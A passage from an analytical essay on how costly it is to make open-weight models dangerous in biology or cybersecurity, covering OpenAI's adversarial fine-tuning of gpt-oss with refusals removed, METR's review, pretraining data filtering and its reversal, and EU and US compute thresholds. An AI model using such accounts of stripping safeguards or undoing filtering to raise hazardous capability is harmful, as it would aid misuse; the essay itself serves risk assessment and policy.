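The small literature of a narrow specialism also repeats each fact less often, which gives a model fewer chances to learn it. Medical facts recur in textbooks, guidelines, flash cards and exam questions, and Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments suggest that such repetition is a large part of how a model learns facts. One pass through the specialism's text would cost less than for a medical model because there would be fewer tokens, but the model would probably retain less from it.

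### Hiring experts and checking answers

Legitimate organisations can hire experts in hazardous fields openly. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) advertises for people with deep, hands-on experience of biological machine-learning models. OpenAI wrote some of its biology questions with Gryphon Scientific, a company that had worked on dangerous biological agents for national security. OpenAI also had 19 scientists with doctorates take another of its tests.

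Someone planning harm can't recruit experts this way, because the experts would have to know something about the work, and any of them might refuse or go to the police. The hourly rates on job boards are no guide to what such a person would pay. Of the four costs, expert labour probably rises the most between medicine and a hazardous field. The increase is smaller for a qualified scientist, who needs less outside help than a novice, and for a state, which can employ its own specialists.

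Evaluation is also harder, because no responsible evaluator can test a model's dangerous instructions by following them, and the benchmarks used instead can have ordinary flaws. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on a widely used multiple-choice test of biology related to misuse, where random guessing should score 25%. They removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. Without that step, a model could have improved its score by learning how the test's writers tended to phrase correct answers.

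A malicious actor could skip formal evaluation, but mistakes in laboratory work can take weeks to show up. The novice trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that a model with high test scores may not make up for a novice's lack of experience.

Cybersecurity is an exception because a program can check whether an attack on a practice system succeeded. Checking therefore costs almost nothing, as in mathematics. A single estimate for all hazardous fields would be misleading for at least one of them.

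### What the base model already knows

General models have made specialised medical training less necessary, and the same seems to be happening in biology. OpenAI's gpt-oss, a general open-weight model, scored 57.6% on HealthBench at its highest reasoning setting, nearly matching o3, then one of OpenAI's most capable closed models. OpenAI doesn't describe any medical specialisation for gpt-oss.

In April 2026, SecureBio tested pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 on written questions about expert-level biology and biosecurity, and the model exceeded every expert score. Its results on tasks it had to carry out were also strong but less conclusive. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the newer model remained highly capable in biology but showed no distinct step change.

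Both are closed models, so their developer can monitor how people use them and add safeguards later. Open-weight models reach similar abilities some months afterwards, and nobody can monitor a downloaded copy. If an open model already contains most of the knowledge an actor would want to add, the actor has little reason to pay for continued pretraining, and the large sums spent on medical models would overstate the cost of specialising a model for a hazardous field.

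No developer has a reason to remove cardiology from a model's training text, but several do remove hazardous subjects. A developer can't do much about the literature, the labour market or the difficulty of testing, but it can decide what goes into its own base model's training text, at least before training.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. They imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect relevant data, and a compute budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars. They assumed this adversary could not train a comparable model from scratch. Training the larger gpt-oss model had taken 2.1 million H100-hours.

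The seven-figure budget is an assumption about what an adversary could afford, not an estimate of what a hazardous capability would cost. It is far above the estimated cost of renting chips for either of the large medical models built on Llama 2, so the assumed adversary would have had more trouble with data and expertise than with chips.

The team removed gpt-oss's refusals and trained it to do better in biology or cybersecurity. They compared the biology version with o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

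| What the test covered | Expert score | gpt-oss after modification |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts and below o3 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts and below o3 |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% by consensus, 63% at the 80th percentile | Between the two expert scores, one point above o3 |
| Long written answers to sensitive questions | about 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |

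In the model card, o3 is ahead on the tacit-knowledge test as well. The one-point difference probably arose because the study used a slightly earlier version of gpt-oss, and it is well within the margin of error anyway.

SecureBio's separate tests were less reassuring. On average, the modified model did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, another open-weight model, with web access. SecureBio also gave it longer tasks and probed it by hand. According to OpenAI, it was less reliable than o3 in this work and its answers had less depth. "Below o3" is therefore a fair description of the internal results but too strong for the external ones.

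OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. The gap was fairly narrow. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had taken the precaution of treating another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, and o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests then in use.

The source of the gains matters more for cost. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing the model's refusals and letting it browse the web. Neither adds much biological knowledge to the model, and looking things up is the cheap option in medicine too. The training aimed at laboratory errors, where the model was furthest behind human experts, didn't close the gap.

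In cybersecurity the extra training achieved even less. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. Removing refusals could not help because the original model never refused these tasks, and browsing rarely helped. Most failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. A better general model might fix those, but more cybersecurity training would not obviously do so.

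This result gives only limited support to the view that specialisation adds little to a strong base. The team didn't expect dramatic changes from more reinforcement learning, because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning before the study began. They did not try continued pretraining, the most expensive kind of further training and the one used in the medical projects, and they acknowledge that it might have added more. The study is therefore weak evidence about continued pretraining, though it is good evidence about further reinforcement learning.

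### Too high or too low as a worst case

Some features of the study make the risk look greater than it would be in a real attempt. The team used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system, which few outsiders could match, and they note that assembling some of the data probably took more expertise than a novice has. An amateur with the same budget would presumably have done worse.

Other features of the study make its result too optimistic. The team says that its training data was small and covered the relevant skills incompletely, and that the software around the model was basic. The team also left the rival open-weight models unmodified. This makes the comparison with gpt-oss conservative, because the rivals would probably have improved too. But it also means the study doesn't measure the worst case for open-weight models as a group.

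OpenAI gave a lot of weight to that comparison. On most of the tests, at least one existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so the release added little to what anyone could already download. Wallace and colleagues themselves point out the weakness in this reasoning, which is that a series of releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level.

The comparison is also out of date. AISI found that recent open-weight models match the cybersecurity performance of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, and o3 came out in April 2025. Someone starting now would have a much better base model than gpt-oss. The study's findings about what further training adds may still hold, but its results for the finished model's capability are of little use for judging newer models.

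### What METR's review covered

OpenAI asked for outside reviews of the method from METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, 17 of them from METR, and OpenAI acted on 11. OpenAI counts nine of METR's recommendations as incorporated, while METR counts eight in its own table.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. It removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request and reports that its conclusions did not change. METR could recommend only steps that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. It did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it, so its involvement isn't an endorsement of the release.

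The review led to improvements. METR thought the test on published laboratory procedures was especially important because it was the only one of the four original biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. An early version of that test had overestimated how well models did, so OpenAI corrected it and retested every model. OpenAI also added training material closer to what the test measured, which made its attempt to strengthen the model more serious.

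METR was not satisfied with what OpenAI disclosed about its thresholds. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology, but did not share them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore see the scores but can't check what score would have stopped the release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper et al., 2026) lists 16 unsolved technical problems and argues that progress depends on openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

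METR notes in a footnote to its review that OpenAI had not asked it to consider actors with more resources than the assumed adversary, whether they increased the model's dual-use abilities on purpose or by accident. Its example is a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the weights for others to use. Leaving such actors out of the threat model may matter more for the price than any of the recommendations.

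Such a company would face none of the obstacles that make a hazardous field expensive for a criminal. It could license text, hire scientists openly and check the model's advice in its own laboratory. Anyone who downloaded the resulting model would benefit from that spending without paying for it, just as EPFL did with Llama 2. Shanghai AI Laboratory has already retrained a model on this scale, releasing a general scientific model after continued pretraining on 5 trillion tokens.

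It is unknown how much of a start-up's work would be useful for causing harm, and most of it might be irrelevant. But if the relevant skills overlap, the cost of building a capability alone would overstate what a malicious actor has to spend, because the actor would only need to pay for the work that a legitimate developer had not already paid for.

### Filtering a subject out of the training text

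Most safeguards suppress knowledge that the model still has, whereas data filtering is meant to prevent the model from acquiring it. This distinction is central to the argument for filtering in EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account of the work by O'Brien and colleagues. If filtering works, the thin-layer methods that made medical fine-tuning cheap should no longer be enough to give the model the missing knowledge.

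O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained some on ordinary text and others on text from which a program had removed documents on biology related to misuse. The strictest filter removed between 8 and 9.5% of documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered baseline on subjects outside biology.

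The team then trained the filtered models on the removed subject. The models resisted up to about 300 million tokens of this training, and this result is the source of the tenfold advantage over later safeguards that the Singapore document cites. The models' scores on the subject also stayed low after further training on unrelated general text, which matters because many downstream developers adapt models for harmless purposes.

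Three hundred million tokens is a lot for fine-tuning but very little for continued pretraining; Meditron-70B was trained on about 160 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues say it isn't a large amount in absolute terms, and that anyone able to do a little of this training could do more at a small extra cost. They expect getting good data to be harder. They cite a collection of documents and test questions, built for research as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material, that cost more than $200,000. They suggest that truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble because it needs rarer expertise, and add that nobody understands well how the effort put into such data relates to its effect.

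This fits the medical evidence quite well, since expert-written examples cost far more than the chips used to train on them. It would also make filtering most useful against people without expertise, and less useful against a state or a well-staffed company.

Filtering had a clear weakness in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, because a filtered model could still make good use of a passage containing the answer when given one. They comment that a person who can find such a passage could simply read it, so the model may add little. That is fair for a single fact but less convincing for a task that involves combining many documents, where a capable model saves a reader a lot of time. One safeguard applied after pretraining made models worse at using supplied passages and worked well alongside filtering, but no combination withstood every attack the team tried.

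The models in this experiment were small and not competitive with other open models of their size, so the result may not hold for larger ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives some evidence that it would. The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for an unwanted subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. The largest filtered model knew roughly as much medicine as an ordinary one trained with a 7,000th of the compute.

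That factor measures how much the model missed during pretraining, so it would be wrong to multiply the cost of a medical model by 7,000. Restoring the knowledge might cost much less, because a developer can train on the missing subject alone.

The results may also differ for other kinds of model. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering was effective and selective in protein models but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards in only 1.4% of the biological models that aren't language models, compared with 95% of the leading language models it examined.

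Filtering also can't be applied to a model that people have already downloaded. If one developer filters its next model and another releases an equally good one without filtering, anyone who wants to specialise a model in a hazardous field can start from the unfiltered one. The cost of specialising then depends on the least careful developer of a strong open-weight model.

### The dispute over OpenAI's filter

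OpenAI filtered the training text for gpt-oss with filters it had built for GPT-4o, and roughly halved the amount it took from several biology datasets. To test whether this had made the model worse at biology, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology text OpenAI had not cut back in the same way, after removing refusals from both. They found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict.

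The team suggests that an adversary might get no quick gains from further pretraining on biology, since training on less of it seems to have made no difference. But they also say, in their list of limitations, that restoring the filtered documents could provide further gains. Both could be true if the filter removed a small amount of important material that the tests didn't cover, though the study can't establish that.

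Other developers have had clearer results. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained models from scratch with and without harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to random guessing, while preserving useful abilities. This seems to mean that the model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing, which is a real effect but leaves most of the advantage in place. As a hypothetical example, if guessing scored 25% and the unfiltered model 55%, the filtered model would score 45%.

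OpenAI's null result is weaker evidence against filtering than it first appears. The two models compared may have differed in many ways besides their biology training text. The comparison mainly tested the effect of cutting that text by about half, which is a small change. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, showing models each fact a tenth as often only halved what they stored. The tests also mostly covered ordinary laboratory skills, which OpenAI had no reason to remove.

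There is still little sign that the filter achieved much. Every model OpenAI tested, including gpt-oss, scored above the human average of 40% on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. We might expect a thorough filter to leave a gap in a model's knowledge here, though web browsing could have hidden it. If the filter failed to remove this knowledge, an adversary would not have to pay to restore it.

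People who work on filtering disagree about how much faith developers have in it. In the discussion on *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, one commenter worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution, and another asks which companies, having seen little about filtering from the developers of open models. Both positions are hard to check. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering without saying precisely what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. According to AISI, the effectiveness of such measures is not publicly known.

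OpenAI could settle much of the dispute about its own filter by pretraining two models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and keeping everything else the same, including any further training. O'Brien and colleagues did this with small models. Doing it at the size of gpt-oss would mean paying for pretraining twice, which is probably why nobody has published a comparison at that size.

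## What laws and release decisions assume about the price

Lawmakers have had to write rules for modified models without knowing how much compute it takes to make a model dangerous. Most of these rules use training compute to decide which models or modifications matter, on the assumption that a modification worth regulating will usually need a lot of it.

### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The provider is whoever develops the model and puts it on the EU market. Under the Act, someone else may turn the model into a new one by modifying it, but the Act doesn't specify when that person becomes a provider too.

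Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a downstream actor that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, its potential for large-scale harm). The Commission treats the use of compute "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model" as an indication of such a change.

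The fraction doesn't seem to have changed since July 2025. The European Commission repeats it in its *General FAQ* and expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The FAQ presents the fraction as the test, while the guidelines call it indicative. The law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that a change could be significant for reasons other than compute. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and that enforcement has started. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

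For most models, a modifier who exceeds the threshold has fairly light duties, which cover only the modification and the data used for it. The duties are much heavier if the original model is classed as having systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The modified model is then classed the same way, and the modifier must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

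### Applying the rule to medical models

Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, so its original training took about

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 8.4 × 10^23 FLOPs

A third of this is 2.8 × 10^23. Meditron-70B's 48.1 billion tokens took about 2.4% of the original compute, and Me-LLaMA 70B's 129 billion took about 6.5%. When further training updates the whole model, the number of parameters cancels out, and the share of compute is simply the share of tokens:

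(6 × N × D_new) ÷ (6 × N × D_original) = D_new ÷ D_original

A developer starting from Llama 2 would have to train on 667 billion tokens to reach the line, almost 14 passes through Meditron's entire collection. At the chip speed and price used earlier, this would cost about $380,000, more than five times the estimate for Me-LLaMA. Even Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens, would have fallen short if a different company had made it, at 25% of Llama 2's original training.

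Large specialisation projects can therefore fall far below the threshold, but that doesn't mean they are dangerous. The two medical models gained a few points on exams, and it would have been right for a rule to exempt them.

The Commission expects few modifications to meet the threshold at present and describes it as "primarily forward-looking". It made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same text takes more compute, so a fixed number would be harder on people who modify large models. This accounts for differences in model size but not in the amount of original training text. The threshold for Llama 2 is 667 billion tokens. Olmo 3, with 32 billion parameters, is less than half the size, but it was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, so its threshold is 1.8 trillion. As developers train base models on more text, people who modify them can add more before the rule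 applies.

If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original training took and can't estimate it, the guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, for any other general-purpose model. If Meta had kept Llama 2's training secret and nobody could estimate its compute, Meditron-70B would still have been below the threshold, but Me-LLaMA, at 5.4 × 10^22, would have been above it. The same project can therefore count as minor or significant depending on what the base model's developer has published.

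Orrick notes that the guidelines also leave unclear whether repeated modifications are counted together, though their emphasis on a model's whole life cycle suggests that the modifications might be. If so, a developer who repeatedly trained Llama 2, each time on as much text as Me-LLaMA's team used, would exceed the threshold on the sixth run.

### American thresholds

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the government on their most powerful models, including how they protected the weights and how the models did in safety tests (Federal Register, 2023). The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

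Biological sequence data records the sequence of units in molecules such as DNA and proteins. The lower threshold therefore covered models that learn from this data, not language models that learn from papers about biology. Intern-S1's continued pretraining took an estimated 6.6 × 10^23 operations, but mostly on ordinary text, so the lower threshold would not have applied. Still, the order's separate thresholds allowed for the possibility that a specialised model might deserve attention at a smaller scale than a general one, which a single compute threshold can't do.

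The order set no separate threshold for modifications, but it directed the Commerce Department to consult the public about open-weight models, including the risk that people would fine-tune them or remove their safeguards. In a 2023 commentary for CNAS, a security think tank in Washington, Paul Scharre wrote that training a foundation model could cost tens of millions of dollars, but that modifying one often cost only a few hundred. His example was removing safeguards, so the figure is weak evidence of what a capability gain costs. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

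Some states now have their own rules. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also uses 10^26 operations but, very differently from the EU rule, counts the original training together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). If a base model is already over 10^26, any modified version is too, however small the change, although whether the modifier or the original developer then has duties is a separate question. A smaller base can leave a modifier far below the threshold. For example, Llama 2's training and Me-LLaMA's together come to less than 1% of it.

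An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have dealt more directly with people who modify models. A California Assembly analysis describes a version that covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered one with more compute than a threshold set by a new state agency. That version also counted giving a model new tools or data as modification. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on the most powerful models too, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. However, state rules may not last, because a draft federal bill published in June would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

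The table applies the main thresholds to Me-LLaMA 70B.

| Rule | Compute that counts | Threshold in FLOPs | Me-LLaMA 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, original compute known | Modification | 2.8 × 10^23 for Llama 2 70B | 5.4 × 10^22, below |
| EU guidelines, original compute unknown, no systemic risk | Modification | 3.3 × 10^22 | 5.4 × 10^22, above |
| US order of 2023, general models (revoked) | Training of the model | 10^26 | 8.9 × 10^23, below |
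| US order of 2023, mainly biological sequences (revoked) | Training of the model | 10^23 | Not applicable |
| California SB 53 | Original training and modifications | 10^26 | 8.9 × 10^23, below |

### Arguments for and against counting compute

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares more than a dozen ways to decide which modified models to regulate. It finds that compute is relatively easy to measure and tends to single out the developers with the most resources. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, using the same rule as in the calculations above. Downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations, and regulation tends to burden the smaller ones most, but a high compute threshold exempts nearly all of those.

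They list three drawbacks: any particular number is somewhat arbitrary, a developer can stop just short of it, and it misses cheap changes such as removing safeguards.

The published projects suggest a more basic problem: similar amounts of compute can produce very different changes. Azerbayev and colleagues doubled the larger Code Llama's score on competition mathematics by training it on about 2% as many tokens as the 2.5 trillion Meta had used. Meditron-70B used a similar share and gained only a few points. If the doubling was a significant change in capability, the one-third rule would have missed it, because 2% is far below a third.

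Compute also doesn't reflect the quality of the data or the expertise behind it. Training on a thousand physician-written answers takes about the same chip time whether they cost $10,000 or $1 million to produce, so a compute threshold would treat both cases alike. Nor would it measure access to data, such as the hospital records that made NYU Langone's models good at hospital predictions.

A rule could instead be based on the type of data. Williams and colleagues consider covering any model fine-tuned on data about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but note that it may be impossible to separate such data from general biology. A rule based on total spending could include experts' pay, but it would miss cheap changes, and developers could keep their spending just below the limit.

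Capability tests would measure what regulators care about. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, describes two ways to do this. An evaluator can compare the original and modified models' scores across a range of abilities, or compare their answers to individual questions. The second method can detect a change that leaves the total score the same. Compute and the amount of training data are faster and cheaper substitutes for these tests, and the study calls for experiments to establish how well they predict changes in behaviour. It leaves the choice of threshold to policymakers.

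Aviation regulators already classify aircraft modifications by their effects. A change is minor if it doesn't appreciably affect properties such as weight, balance or structural strength, however much work it took. Anyone who makes a change with larger effects has to test the modified aircraft and get it certified. Williams and colleagues suggest that a similar distinction could work for AI models.

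Regulators know which properties of an aircraft to measure, but benchmarks for dangerous biology are much less reliable, and paying experts to grade answers can cost more than the training. Evaluators can also test a modified model only once it exists, while a compute threshold can apply before the modification begins.

Williams and colleagues propose a rule that would cover a modifier only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or had another reason to think the risk might be unacceptable. Such reasons include a warning from the original developer, a marked improvement on tasks used in high-risk fields, and heavy use of compute. They suggest 10% of the threshold for regulating base models as an example of heavy use. If that threshold were the EU's 10^25, 10% would be 10^24, which is still more than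 the estimated 7.9 × 10^23 for Intern-S1-Pro. Compute alone would rarely trigger the rule, but the other criteria could cover small modifications.

Combining a compute threshold with capability tests seems better than relying on either alone. A low compute threshold could determine which developers have to run inexpensive tests, and the results could determine which of them need a fuller assessment. This would be more work for small developers than the one-third rule, but much less than fully evaluating every modified model.

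### Deciding whether to release the weights

None of these thresholds would stop someone who downloads a model, modifies it privately and ignores the law. The EU rule applies only to people who put a model on the market. It could cover METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains a model and publishes the result, but only if the change counted as significant. The original developer's decision to publish the weights may therefore be the last effective control on someone who modifies the model with malicious intent.

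The reasoning behind that decision can be written as

C + G < T

C is the model's capability in a hazardous field once its refusals are gone, G is the most a plausible downstream actor could add, and T is the level the developer considers unacceptable. These quantities have no common scale, so developers compare test scores and use their judgement. An allowance for G is often called a buffer. According to Williams and colleagues, several developers, including Google DeepMind, already build buffers into their capability assessments.

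The size of G depends on whom the developer has in mind. A third of the H100-hours used to train the larger gpt-oss model would cost about $1.4 million at $2 an hour, so the seven-figure budget in OpenAI's worst-case study could be above or below the EU line. The study left out continued pretraining, so it didn't test everything that budget could buy.

The EU guidelines place duties on developers who make large changes to systemic-risk models, partly because the European Commission thinks the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such changes would affect the risk. This seems to imply that the provider should be able to foresee the effects of smaller changes. That is a lot to expect if a "smaller" change can involve more than a trillion tokens of further training. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can set an upper bound on how much a given amount of fine-tuning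 will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that anyone will develop one soon.

A developer can partly avoid estimating G by asking, as OpenAI did, whether a release would add anything to what is already available. If an equally good open-weight model exists, a downstream actor could modify that one instead, probably at a similar cost. This comparison works less well if only the existing model's developer filtered a subject out of the training data. The two models may then perform similarly on general tests but need very different amounts of further training in that subject.

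Buffers also become outdated, because the same budget buys more training as compute gets cheaper. A company that keeps its weights private can respond by restricting fine-tuning or withdrawing the model, but one that publishes them has to choose a buffer that will still be large enough years later, when better data may also be available.
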